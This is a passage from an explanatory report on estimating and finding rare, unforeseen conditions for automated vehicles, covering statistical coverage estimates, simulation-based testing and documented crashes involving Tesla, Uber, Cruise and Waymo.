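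Heavy tails also help Good–Turing, which can reach any relative accuracy if the expected number of single cells keeps growing with the sample. With a heavy tail, that number does keep growing, because rare kinds keep appearing for the first time. The table applies the error formula to the exponential and the power law used earlier to compare light and heavy tails.

| Surprises in the sample | Tail | Kinds seen once | Unseen mass | Typical relative error |
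|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Exponential | 14 | 0.14% | 37% |
| 10,000 | Power law | 280 | 2.8% | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | Exponential | 14 | 0.0014% | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | Power law | 2,800 | 0.28% | 2% |

The power law leaves far more of the domain unseen than the exponential does, but developers can measure how much. The exponential leaves little unseen, and the estimate of that amount depends on about 14 kinds, no matter how much data developers collect.

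### Repeated frames and hand-picked examples

The error figures assume independent examples, but examples from road recordings are rarely independent. Suppose developers cut their recordings into 100,000 short segments, and conditions change about once every 100 segments, each time to one of 100,000 equally common cells. The recordings then cover only about 1,000 cells, and 99 per cent of the domain is unseen. But conditions usually stay in the same cell for many segments in a row, so only about ten cells occur exactly once, and the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen mass is 0.01 per cent.

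*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) uses this kind of "sticky" data to show that the error doesn't disappear with more data if the domain is large enough. It proposes a windowed version of the estimate, which ignores each segment's neighbours within a set distance and checks whether the same cell occurs anywhere else. With a window of several hundred segments, the estimate would be about 99 per cent in this example.

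The window must be longer than the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps after which the starting condition no longer affects the current one. Accuracy then depends on the number of segments divided by the mixing time, which Pananjady and colleagues call the effective sample size. Here, 100,000 segments give an effective sample size of about 1,000, so developers know little more than they would from 1,000 independent segments. They may not know the mixing time. They can tune the window from the data, but the proven error bound doesn't cover a window chosen that way.

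Some driving conditions last much longer than a single drive. For example, all the drives from one depot in one winter share a climate and a road network. A window of a few minutes removes the repetition between video frames but not the dependence between drives.

Deliberately selected data causes a different problem, because the estimate then reflects how developers chose the data, not how often the vehicle will meet something new. If they stage every rare case twice, no cell has exactly one example, and the estimate is zero. If they delete duplicates until each cell has one example, the estimate is 100 per cent.

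Developers can avoid this by recording a fresh random sample of ordinary operation and comparing it with their development data. The share of fresh drives whose cell is missing from the development data is a direct estimate of the unseen mass. This estimate requires no single cells and no assumption about how the development data was collected, but the fresh drives must still be independent and representative.

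### Cells with too few examples

A cell with one example isn't unseen, but one example is rarely enough for a learned model. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, a preprint, extend the idea to cells with little data. They define blind-spot mass as

B(τ) = Σ P(x), summed over all cells x with fewer than τ examples,

where P(x) is the probability of the cell in operation. With a threshold of τ = 1, this is the unseen mass. Pal and colleagues also suggest weighting each cell by the harm a failure would cause. In their illustration, a fall counts five times as much as walking.

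They applied the measure to wearable sensors that recognise human activities. They described 1,533 five-second windows from the public data set PAMAP2 at three levels of detail. Activity alone gave 14 states, adding sensor tilt gave 44, and adding movement intensity as well gave 78. Blind-spot mass necessarily rose with each refinement, because splitting a state can only reduce the number of examples in each part.

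Pal and colleagues' main result is that about 95 per cent of the mass lies in states with fewer than five examples. They also found this in two other data sets, one of 1,674 windows from an industry partner, described in finer detail, and one of 275 hospital admissions, grouped by main diagnosis. They take the agreement as evidence that such blind spots are a general property of deployed machine learning.

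The agreement is weak evidence for this, because the researchers chose how finely to divide the data, and a coarser division would have given a lower figure. With 78 states, at most 312 of the 1,533 PAMAP2 windows (20 per cent) could have been in states with fewer than five examples. For 95 per cent of 1,674 windows to be in such states, the data must be divided into almost 400 states.

The hospital sample is also very small. The figure of 94.9 per cent means that only 14 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis that occurred at least five times, so at most two diagnoses reached that threshold. A sample of 275,000 admissions would probably give a much lower figure with the same set of diagnoses. The PAMAP2 windows come from only two people. A new window starts every 2.5 seconds, so each shares half its data with the next, and this sort of repetition hides single cells.

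There is a problem with the calculation too. The preprint presents blind-spot mass as a Good–Turing method, but its results use each state's share of the sample as its probability. A state without examples gets a probability of zero, so the calculated value for τ = 1 is always zero, even if most of the domain is unseen. A formula that follows from Pananjady and colleagues' account of Good–Turing is

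B(τ) ≈ (f₁ + 2f₂ + … + τf_τ) / n,

where f_τ is the number of cells seen exactly τ times. The preprint's method leaves out the last term. For the hospital data at τ = 5, that term can add at most one diagnosis with five admissions, or 1.8 percentage points. The mistake therefore barely affects the 95 per cent figure, but it makes the method useless for estimating the unseen mass itself.

Even a correct figure of 95 per cent would not mean that the model fails 95 per cent of the time. Pal and colleagues split accuracy into two parts:

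accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on well-supported states + B × accuracy on the others.

However the states are divided, blind-spot mass limits a model's accuracy only to the extent that the model does badly on states with few examples, and developers have to measure that separately. For example, if 95 per cent of cases fall in those states, a model that is right 80 per cent of the time on them and always right on the rest has an accuracy of 81 per cent.

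### The rule of three

Even if developers record a fresh random sample and none of its drives falls into a missing cell, the unseen mass could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance that m independent drives all miss it is (1 − p)ᵐ. This chance drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/m, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 drives without a missing cell, developers can be 95 per cent confident that the unseen mass is below 1 in 1,000. Lowering that limit to 1 in a million takes 3 million such drives.

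The same rule appears in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for testing whether a catalogue of traffic scenarios is complete. The researchers trained a neural network to sort three-second scenes from German motorways into categories. They then added an imaginary category with a chosen frequency and simulated random draws until every category had appeared. The table gives the number of scenes needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing every category.

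| Known categories | New category: 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

In the last column, the imaginary category is so rare that it largely determines the result, and the numbers are close to the 300,000 given by the rule of three. In the first column, the known categories matter more. With 128 of them, some are apparently much rarer than 1 in 1,000, and the simulation has to continue until those appear too. The network's training set had 9,841 scenes, enough by this test for 64 categories but not for 128. Roßberg and colleagues call the figures approximations because they ran far fewer simulations than their precision target required.

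The method has two weaknesses as a test of a real domain. The researchers balanced the data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and lane keeping were about equally common, which they are not on a motorway. The category frequencies therefore don't measure how common each category is in real traffic. The network also assigns each scene to the nearest category, so a scene unlike any other still counts as an example of a known category.

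Third, the calculation allows for only one unknown category. If there were 100, each occurring once in 1,000 scenes, a sample of 3,000 would miss five on average. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the total unseen mass only when developers apply it to a fresh sample, as in the first example.

### From unseen conditions to harm

An unseen cell is not necessarily dangerous. Abrecht and colleagues want developers to argue separately that unknown conditions contribute little enough to the residual risk. Such an argument needs both the unseen mass and how often the system causes harm in unseen cells.

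If a developer's vehicles enter an unseen cell on one drive in 250, and the developer can accept harm from such cells on one drive in a million, then at most 1 in 4,000 of the drives in unseen cells may end in harm. By the rule of three, showing this takes 12,000 harmless drives in unseen cells, and therefore 3 million drives in total. The developer would need the same 3 million without dividing the domain into cells. Knowing the unseen mass helps direct the work, but it doesn't reduce the random driving needed for proof. To get by with less, developers need other evidence about how the system behaves in unfamiliar conditions, such as simulation results.

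For deaths, the numbers are far larger. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated them for RAND, an American research organisation. Their starting point was the US rate in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If R is the probability of getting through a mile without a death, and C the desired confidence, the number of miles without a death is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln R.

At 95 per cent confidence, this gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. At 50 per cent confidence, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, about 64 million miles would be enough. If one death occurs during the test, the requirement at 95 per cent confidence rises to about 435 million miles.

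Driving these distances would show only that a fleet is no worse than the benchmark. To estimate its death rate to within 20 per cent, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the same hundred cars, and a safer fleet would need even longer. If the fleet's true death rate were 20 per cent lower than the human rate, Kalra and Paddock's method implies that it would have to drive about 5 billion miles before researchers were likely to detect the difference.

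Butler and Finelli made a similar argument about life-critical software, such as flight controls, in 1993. By the rule of three, engineers who want to show that a system has fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours must run it for 3 billion hours without one, which would take a single machine about 340,000 years.

Injuries and ordinary crashes are common enough to measure in road tests. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would show that a fleet's injury rate is no higher. But most injuries probably happen in fairly ordinary circumstances, and a system can do well in those while handling a rare and deadly condition badly.

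### What fleet mileage shows about rare cases

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to measure the safety of driverless cars accurately until many of them were on the road. Early test fleets were much too small for this. Kalra and Paddock report that Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015 and had 11 crashes, two with injuries and none with deaths. At the human rate, there would be about one reported injury over that distance. Two crashes with injuries are too few to tell whether the cars were safer or less safe than human drivers.

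Robotaxi companies have since driven much further. Readers can use the table to interpret any mileage a company reports. The last column is the chance that the fleet has met a particular condition that occurs once in a billion miles.

| Fleet miles | Deaths expected at the human rate | Highest plausible death rate if none occurred, per 100 million miles | Chance of having met the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
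| 10 million | 0.1 | 30 | 1% |
| 100 million | 1.1 | 3 | 10% |
| 300 million | 3.3 | 1 | 26% |
| 1 billion | 10.9 | 0.3 | 63% |

A fleet that has driven 100 million miles without a death could still be nearly three times as deadly as human drivers. After 300 million miles without a death, it would have shown with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no worse than the 2013 human average.

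Mileage records have one major advantage over any count of cells: they include harm from conditions nobody has named. This holds even in Koopman's second world, where almost no surprise repeats, because surprises together occur at a steady rate that a long record can measure. Engineers can therefore have good evidence about a fleet's total risk from rare conditions without having seen most of those conditions.

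The evidence applies only to the conditions in which the fleet drove and the software it used. A company that expands from a dry city to a snowy one can't assume its record will hold there. A software update may fix one failure and cause another, so miles driven with the old version are weaker evidence about the new one. If a company counted only the miles since its latest update, it might never reach 275 million.

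Comparisons with human drivers also depend on the benchmark. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles rises to 382 after correcting for unreported crashes. A fleet that records every minor collision would look much worse against the first figure than against the second. The national average also includes roads, weather and vehicles that the fleet may never encounter, such as motorcycles, whose death rate is about 20 times the overall rate.

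Finally, miles are not independent when one event affects every vehicle in a city. A thousand robotaxis might drive 50 million miles in a year and still experience only one winter. If a severe flood hits the city once in ten years on average, the year's record has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no flood. Doubling the number of vehicles would double the mileage without changing that chance.

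## How do developers search for rare cases, and does adding them help?

A fleet may need decades of driving to encounter a particular rare condition. To find rare cases sooner, developers search their existing recordings, provoke dangerous situations in a simulator, or generate artificial scenes.

### Searching the recordings

Test vehicles record far more than people can label, so developers must choose what to label. The simplest method is a trigger, a rule that saves a recording when something suggests trouble, such as hard braking or a safety driver taking the wheel. Triggers miss cases in which the vehicle drove on as if nothing were wrong. Developers can also search by description. A vision-language model relates text to images, so an engineer can type "mattress on the road" and look through the closest matches. The images don't need to be tagged beforehand, but an engineer still has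 to think of a case to search for it.

Other methods don't require developers to name a rare case before searching for it. In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022) tested two such methods at the robotaxi company Waymo. They wanted to find unusual members of familiar classes, such as irregularly shaped vehicles or pedestrians in Halloween costumes. Counting labels doesn't reveal these, because they are labeled only "vehicle" or "pedestrian".

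Their first method estimates how densely the data fills the space around each object:

1. Train a detector on the recordings that already have labels.
2. Run it on the unlabelled recordings. For each object it finds, take the network's internal features inside the object's box and compress them into a short list of numbers, x.
3. Train a normalizing flow, a network that turns the distribution of these lists into a simple bell curve by reversible steps. The density at x is then log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|, where z is the transformed point and the last term corrects for stretching.
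4. Rank the objects by −log p(x), so that the rarest come first.

The second method measures disagreement between copies of the detector. Jiang and colleagues trained five copies from different random starting points and calculated the variance of their confidence scores for each object. The variance is high if some copies are sure of an object and others miss it.

### Rare objects and hard objects

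Detectors disagree about an object either because it is rare or because it is hard. If it is rare, the training data lacks similar examples, and adding some should help. More examples don't help with a hard object, like the nearly hidden pedestrian Abrecht and colleagues describe, because the object is ambiguous in itself. A hard object may be so far away or so well hidden that the lidar returns only a few points.

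To separate the two, Jiang and colleagues kept only objects less than 50 metres away with more than 200 lidar points. They compared the methods on the Waymo Open Dataset, which has 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds each. They kept the human labels for 10 per cent of the training set and treated the rest as unlabelled. They used each method to choose 1,268 tracks, or recordings of a single object over time, for people to label. This was about 3 per cent of the unlabelled tracks. Vehicles longer than 7 metres served as a known rare group.

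| How the tracks were chosen | Share of large vehicles |
|---|---|
| At random | 2.6% |
| Disagreement | 13.7% |
| Disagreement, without hard objects | 24.6% |
| Low density | 30.6% |
| Low density, without hard objects | 31.9% |

The best method found about 400 large vehicles, compared with about 33 for random selection. Removing hard objects nearly doubled the share that disagreement found.

After the researchers retrained the detector, its average precision on large vehicles rose from 43.6 to about 57 per cent, a reported relative gain of 31 per cent. The detector that scored 43.6 per cent had automatic labels for the unlabelled recordings but no extra human labels, so some of the gain might come from having more human labels of any kind. However, Jiang and colleagues report that their methods did better than choosing examples by difficulty, uncertainty or simple rules, especially on unusual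 objects.

Another comparison more strongly supports separating rare cases from hard ones. The researchers let one method use the correct labels to pick the tracks that the detector got wrong or was unsure about. The method mostly picked difficult objects, and labelling them did not improve the detector, even though access to the correct labels should be a great advantage. Developers who add their system's failures to the training data may therefore gain little if the failures come from missing information.

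With human labels for every track, the detector scored 60 per cent on large vehicles and 90 per cent on vehicles of regular size. Labelling about 6 per cent of the remaining tracks was enough to match the score on large vehicles. The gap between the two sizes may exist because the recordings contain too few large vehicles, or because large vehicles are harder to outline. In either case, choosing tracks more carefully from the same recordings is unlikely to close it.

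Both methods also depend on the detector they are meant to improve. If the detector misses an object, that object has no box and so no density. If all five copies miss it, they agree, and the variance is zero. The hard-object filter also removes rare things that are far away, such as a horse at 60 metres. People still have to sort the results, because the rarest items included vehicle parts and mislabelled boxes as well as a motorcycle underneath a trailer.

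### Simulating events that hardly ever happen

A simulator can produce situations that no vehicle has recorded. In the simplest approach, naive Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws N traffic situations at random from a distribution P₀ that represents normal traffic. It then counts the dangerous ones:

p̂ = (1/N) Σ 1{f(Xᵢ) ≤ γ}.

Here f measures how safe situation Xᵢ was, for example by the shortest time to a collision, and γ is the limit below which it counts as dangerous. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, give the relative error as roughly √((1 − p)/(Np)), where p is the true probability. To estimate p to within a fraction ε, the simulator therefore needs about

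N = 1/(p ε²)

runs. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the probability of a crash in any one time step between one in a billion and one in a million. For an error of 10 per cent, this means between 100 million and 100 billion independent time steps.

Importance sampling reduces the number by making dangerous situations more common and then correcting for it. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens on one trip in a million, and the tested vehicle crashes in half of these cases. Its crash rate is 1 in 2 million trips. Now the engineers change the simulator so that a cut-in happens on one trip in ten. Cut-ins are then 100,000 times too common, so each resulting crash counts as only 1/100,000 of a crash. In 10,000 simulated trips there are about 1,000 cut-ins and 500 crashes, and the estimate is

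500 × 0.00001 / 10,000 = 1 in 2 million.

The typical error is about 4 per cent. Naive simulation would need about a billion trips to be as precise.

If the simulator draws situations from a distribution Q instead of P₀, each situation x gets the weight P₀(x)/Q(x). The ideal Q would produce only dangerous situations, in their natural proportions, but constructing it requires the probability that the engineers want to estimate. O'Kelly and colleagues approximated it with the cross-entropy method. They simulated a batch of situations, picked out the most dangerous few per cent, shifted Q towards them and repeated the process.

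They applied this to a stretch of motorway in California with five other cars, controlled by neural networks trained on recorded traffic. The method learned to box in the tested car and to make the cars behind it drive 20 per cent faster. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as naive simulation. The gain was modest, partly because each situation had about 500 variables and the researchers had to restrict the search to keep the weights stable.

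### Fewer tests by thousands of times

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, achieved much larger gains by changing the traffic only at critical moments. Moments when no nearby car could cause a crash contain no information about danger, so the researchers deleted them from the training data and joined the rest together. This removed over 99 per cent of the time steps on simulated motorways. A neural network then learned from the remaining data how often the most threatening car should make an aggressive move, while all the other cars drove normally.

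The table shows how many tests it takes to estimate a crash rate to within 30 per cent. The figures for ordinary traffic on the tracks are calculated, because nobody could run that many tests.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Accelerated traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated motorway, two lanes, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 |
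| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

On the tracks, a real car running the open-source driving software Autoware reacted to virtual traffic. On the simulated motorway, Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million ordinary tests to check their results, and the weighted crash rates matched those from the ordinary tests for each type of crash.

Checking the results against ordinary simulation matters because importance sampling can give a precise but wrong answer. One version of the training led to estimated crash rates that were too low, which the researchers discovered through this comparison. The 156 track tests have no such comparison, and the calculated error can look small because an important kind of crash never occurred in the sample.

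The choice of critical moments can also hide failures. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a later version of the University of Michigan group's method in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. This version decides which car is most threatening by estimating how likely a human driver would be to crash in the tested vehicle's place. If the software fails in a situation that any human would find easy, the method doesn't make that situation more common. The method's overall estimate remains correct on average over very many tests, but a small number of tests will probably miss the failure.

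### The answer depends on the assumed traffic

If dangerous cut-ins happen on one trip in 100,000, ten times as often as the engineers in the example assumed, their estimated crash rate is ten times too low. The calculated error would still be 4 per cent, and more simulation would reduce it without correcting the estimate. When Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, they mean that the estimates match their ordinary simulation on average. O'Kelly and colleagues also point out that the probability is meaningful only if the distribution of normal traffic can be estimated.

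As with Wiesbrock's ontology, the tests never include a condition that the traffic model leaves out. Feng and colleagues modelled moving vehicles and road shape, but not weather.

*TeraSim* (2025), which presents the Michigan group's simulator, explains that hand-written scenarios can't yield a reliable crash rate because their frequency in testing doesn't match their frequency in real traffic. Developers can still use them to find failures. O'Kelly and colleagues note that their search finds dangerous situations efficiently even when the traffic model is inaccurate, although it can then rank their probabilities wrongly.

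In the newer method, Liu and colleagues build the traffic model in two steps. They first fit the behaviour of simulated drivers to recordings of real traffic. Because the recordings contain too few crashes, they then add human error. At each moment, a simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They adjust the probabilities of different errors, at most doubling or halving each one per round, until the simulated types of crash match accident statistics.

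*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.93 simulated crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 on Michigan's roads. The tuning may account for part of this agreement. The researchers had no real data to compare with the simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times.

Even a perfect match for human crashes would leave the result for an automated vehicle uncertain. Both of these imaginary worlds have 3 human crashes per million miles:

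| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cut-ins per million miles | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share that a human driver fails to avoid | 3% | 0.3% |
| Human crashes per million miles | 3 | 3 |
| Crashes of a vehicle that fails to avoid 10% | 10 | 100 |

To tell the worlds apart, engineers need to know how often cut-ins happen, including harmless ones. Traffic recordings help, but the most dangerous cut-ins are rare in them too.

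*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) argues that existing simulations of dangerous situations are biased in how drivers behave, how vehicles move and how often events occur. Its system, CrashSim, retrieves real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated vehicles. This should make the simulated crashes more realistic, but accident records contain few of the near misses that would distinguish the two worlds above.

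### What the search found in Autoware

Liu and colleagues used their method on a newer version of Autoware. In about 3,500 simulated laps of a small urban test site, it crashed about once every 330 miles, around 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. They didn't know how the software worked internally, and the test still revealed specific faults:

- At a small roundabout, another vehicle in a particular position made the car plan a new path and then get stuck. The researchers reported the error, and Autoware's developers fixed it.
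- When the car had the right of way, it didn't react to aggressive vehicles until they had entered its path.
- The car stopped in the middle of a junction to yield to a vehicle that was facing a red light, because its prediction software ignored traffic lights. The manual already listed this limitation.

The first fault is a rare case that nobody would have put on a list. The study shows that searching finds faults, but it doesn't report how much the repair lowered the crash rate.

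Importance sampling is hardly necessary for a vehicle that crashes once every 330 miles, since naive simulation would need only about 10,000 miles to estimate the rate to within 30 per cent. Feng and colleagues' comparison on the simulated motorway is better evidence that the approach works for systems that rarely crash.

The software also had trouble with ordinary driving. It passed 6 of 14 tests of basic skills, and in 79 per cent of simulated cases it hit a pedestrian who was crossing the road away from a marked crossing. Part I cites a study in which over 90 per cent of automated-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. So developers who concentrate on rare cases may neglect more common failures. But a situation that looks ordinary to a person can produce unusual sensor data.

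These simulations couldn't test that level because the researchers bypassed the car's perception software and gave the car the true position of every object. Their search could find rare combinations of movements, but not problems caused by unfamiliar objects, glare or fog. O'Kelly and colleagues did produce camera images and lidar data for the software under test. The simulation ran about 15 times more slowly with camera images, which partly explains why large searches often leave perception out.

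### Driving by what the network sees

Developers can also create rare cases for perception and add them to the training data. In *A-Eye*, Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk (2022) used two human drivers to find such cases. Each driver had a steering wheel connected to the same car in the driving simulator CARLA. The first driver saw only the output of a segmentation network, a picture in which each kind of object has its own colour. The second saw the normal scene and took over when the first was about to do something dangerous.

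Each intervention suggested that the network had missed something important, so the system saved the preceding three seconds. The researchers stopped training the network early so that it would make more mistakes. The second driver then had to intervene every 3.3 kilometres on average.

The researchers collected 50 cases involving pedestrians, comprising 1,500 images, and substituted them for 1,500 ordinary training images. The new images contained more pedestrians than those they replaced. To separate the effect of more pedestrians from the effect of danger, the researchers made another training set with about as many pedestrian pixels but none of the selected cases. They trained a new network fully on each set and used intersection over union to measure how well it outlined pedestrians.

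| Training data | Score in critical scenes | Score in ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 46.0% | 49.4% |
| More pedestrians | 54.0% | 55.9% |
| Critical cases | 56.8% | 53.8% |

The critical cases raised the score in critical scenes by 10.8 percentage points, but 8.0 of those points came from simply adding pedestrians. According to the paper's text, adding pedestrians had no positive effect, but its figures contradict this. Choosing dangerous scenes raised the score in critical scenes by a further 2.8 points and lowered it by 2.0 points in ordinary ones, a small side effect of the kind Abrecht and colleagues warned about.

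Kowol and colleagues then repeated the drives without telling the drivers which network they were using. The average distance between interventions was 13.8 kilometres with critical cases in the training data, compared with 7.7 for the original mix and 7.5 for the mix with more pedestrians. There were only 11, 13 and 21 interventions, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

People using this method judge danger from the whole situation, which is an advantage over Waymo's methods, which rank single objects. But the second driver can notice only what the simulator, CARLA, contains. It has a fixed set of objects, and the researchers had set rain and fog to zero. A network error that didn't affect the first driver's steering would also go unrecorded. The drivers learned to ignore patches that the network briefly mistook for pedestrians or vehicles, though an automated planner might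 have braked for them.

### Do generated cases transfer to real roads?

Both the training and test images in A-Eye came from CARLA, so the experiment doesn't show whether the added cases help a network recognize real pedestrians. A network could learn how CARLA draws people in dangerous places, and this might not help with camera images. A fair test would train one network with generated cases and another with the same number of ordinary images, then compare them on real recordings of the rare condition. Developers often don't have such recordings, but they can use a common condition as a stand-in. For example, they can remove all real buses from the training data, add generated ones and test on real buses. Even a good result wouldn't show whether the generator does as well with things that are truly rare.

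Liu and colleagues hope that learned world models, such as NVIDIA's Cosmos, will make simulations more realistic. These networks learn from recordings how scenes look and change, and can then generate new ones. However, the researchers say that accurately imitating human drivers over longer periods is still very difficult.

A generator can produce images that its training data lacks. If it has learned about motorways from one recording and horses from another, it may be able to put a horse on a motorway. The new image is useful if the perception network lacked examples of that combination. But if none of the generator's data shows how horses react to traffic, it has no basis for predicting their behaviour. It may produce a plausible but wrong reaction, such as a horse standing still when a real one would bolt, and a system trained on this could learn to expect the wrong behaviour.

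Information about cases a fleet hasn't recorded has to come from outside its recordings. Developers can supply it through a text prompt or a simulator's physics, or by training the generator on far more than driving data. A generator trained only on the fleet's recordings can rearrange what the fleet has recorded, but it adds no evidence about how often anything else occurs. Generated examples therefore can't reduce the estimated unseen mass, though they can better prepare the system for some of the cases that contribute to it.

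### Broad training instead of a longer list

Developers could also give the driving system itself broader knowledge. A network trained on millions of varied images may recognise a horse on a motorway even if the driving data contains none. An exhaustive list of rare cases would then be less important, because developers wouldn't need to know in advance which animal will turn up.

Some evidence from anomaly detection supports this idea. Jiang and colleagues report that normalizing flows often fail when applied directly to pixels, and can even assign higher probability to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. They cite Kirichenko and colleagues, who largely fixed this by first passing the images through a network trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs. The features from that network reflected what was in the picture rather than the local pattern of pixels. This helps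 a system detect unfamiliar inputs, which is easier than choosing the right response to them.

Broad training also makes coverage harder to measure. If the training data includes a huge collection of internet images, nobody has tagged them by the attributes of the ODD. A good result on a strange object could mean that the model generalises well, or that similar pictures were in the collection. To tell which, researchers need either access to the training data, which outsiders rarely have, or recordings made after the model was trained.

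They can at least test the finished vehicle. Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of its Full Self-Driving software on a track, where it had only the information from its own sensors. Robotic platforms moved a dummy car across its path in five tests and a dummy child in another five. The Tesla passed all ten, but with so few tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Every developer also already plans for turning cars and children crossing the road, so these tests can't show how the software handles a case that nobody anticipated.

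## Which unforeseen cases have deployed systems met?

The best-documented failures of automated vehicles mostly involved things that any driver could have named beforehand, such as a person crossing the street, a stopped school bus or a flooded road. A case is foreseen if someone named it during development, and covered if the development data contains enough examples of it. A vehicle can still mishandle a case that was both foreseen and covered, because its response also depends on planning software, rules and remote staff.

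The road cases here all come from the United States, where two federal agencies publish detailed accounts. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and publishes the recall reports that manufacturers file.

### A white trailer and a woman with a bicycle

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was driving along a Florida highway under Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when a truck turned left across its lanes. The car hit the trailer and the Tesla's driver died, according to NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017). Tesla said Autopilot had failed to perceive the white trailer against a brightly lit sky. The regulator calculated that the driver should have had at least seven seconds to see the trailer before the crash.

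By Tesla's account the case was non-semantic, since a trailer is a familiar object and only its lack of contrast was unusual. But perception was only part of the problem. The regulator found no defect and noted that the automatic emergency brakes of the time were not designed to work reliably when another vehicle crosses the car's path. Engineers had therefore foreseen this type of crash but had not required the brakes to handle it. More pictures of white trailers might not have prevented it.

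In March 2019, another Tesla drove under a semitrailer at Delray Beach, also in Florida, and the impact sheared off its roof, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. This crash repeated the earlier case within three years if that case is defined as "a trailer across the road", but perhaps not if it is defined as "a white trailer against a bright sky".

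On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the street away from any crossing. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* notes that it was night, but the road was dry and had street lighting. Streetsblog USA (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the system sensed her nearly six seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It kept switching its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, so it couldn't predict her path correctly. It identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact, which WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports was too late to brake safely.

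The investigators wrote that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". People and bicycles were familiar, but their location was unusual, like that of a traffic cone in the middle of a lane. The description of what the system should expect was incomplete, as in ISO's example of the omitted road signs.

Uber then changed its software extensively. Fortune (2019) reports the company's claim that the new version would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The claim is weak evidence of how the software would handle other pedestrians, because it is Uber's own assessment of one crash it had already studied. The human backup had also failed, because the safety driver was watching a video.

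### A pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the accident second by second and found that the robotaxi could not have predicted it, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The robotaxi's sensors registered the other car's collision with the woman, and the robotaxi slowed slightly just before hitting her.

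The robotaxi should then have made an emergency stop, but it kept driving and dragged her 20 feet. She survived. According to Fox Business, this happened because the system failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position.

The full sequence is so unusual that few teams would have listed it in advance. A broader description, "the car has hit someone and their location is unknown", would have been easier to foresee, and staying stopped is reasonable in nearly every case it covers. The case is semantic in that a person lying against or under a car is a known kind of object in an unfamiliar form. A lack of such examples may have contributed to the errors, but the published summary of Exponent's findings doesn't attribute them to missing data.

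California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, the state's reasons included the company's failure to disclose the dragging at their meeting the morning after the accident. Koopman (2024) reports that Cruise removed many of its leaders and then cut 24 per cent of its workforce.

### Why robotaxis drove past stopped school buses

American drivers have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, and Waymo had prepared its cars to do so. In autumn 2025, some of the cars stopped for a bus and then drove on too early. Waymo explains how this happened in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025):

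1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm.
2. A separate feature was meant to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses.
3. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the car predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
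4. The car then moved off to get out of the way, although the bus was still signalling.

The feature in step 2 had existed before without causing this behaviour. The fault came from combining it with the new predictions, so more images of school buses would probably not have prevented it. A test in which the car must wait until the bus switches off its lights might have revealed the fault if Waymo had repeated the test with the new software.

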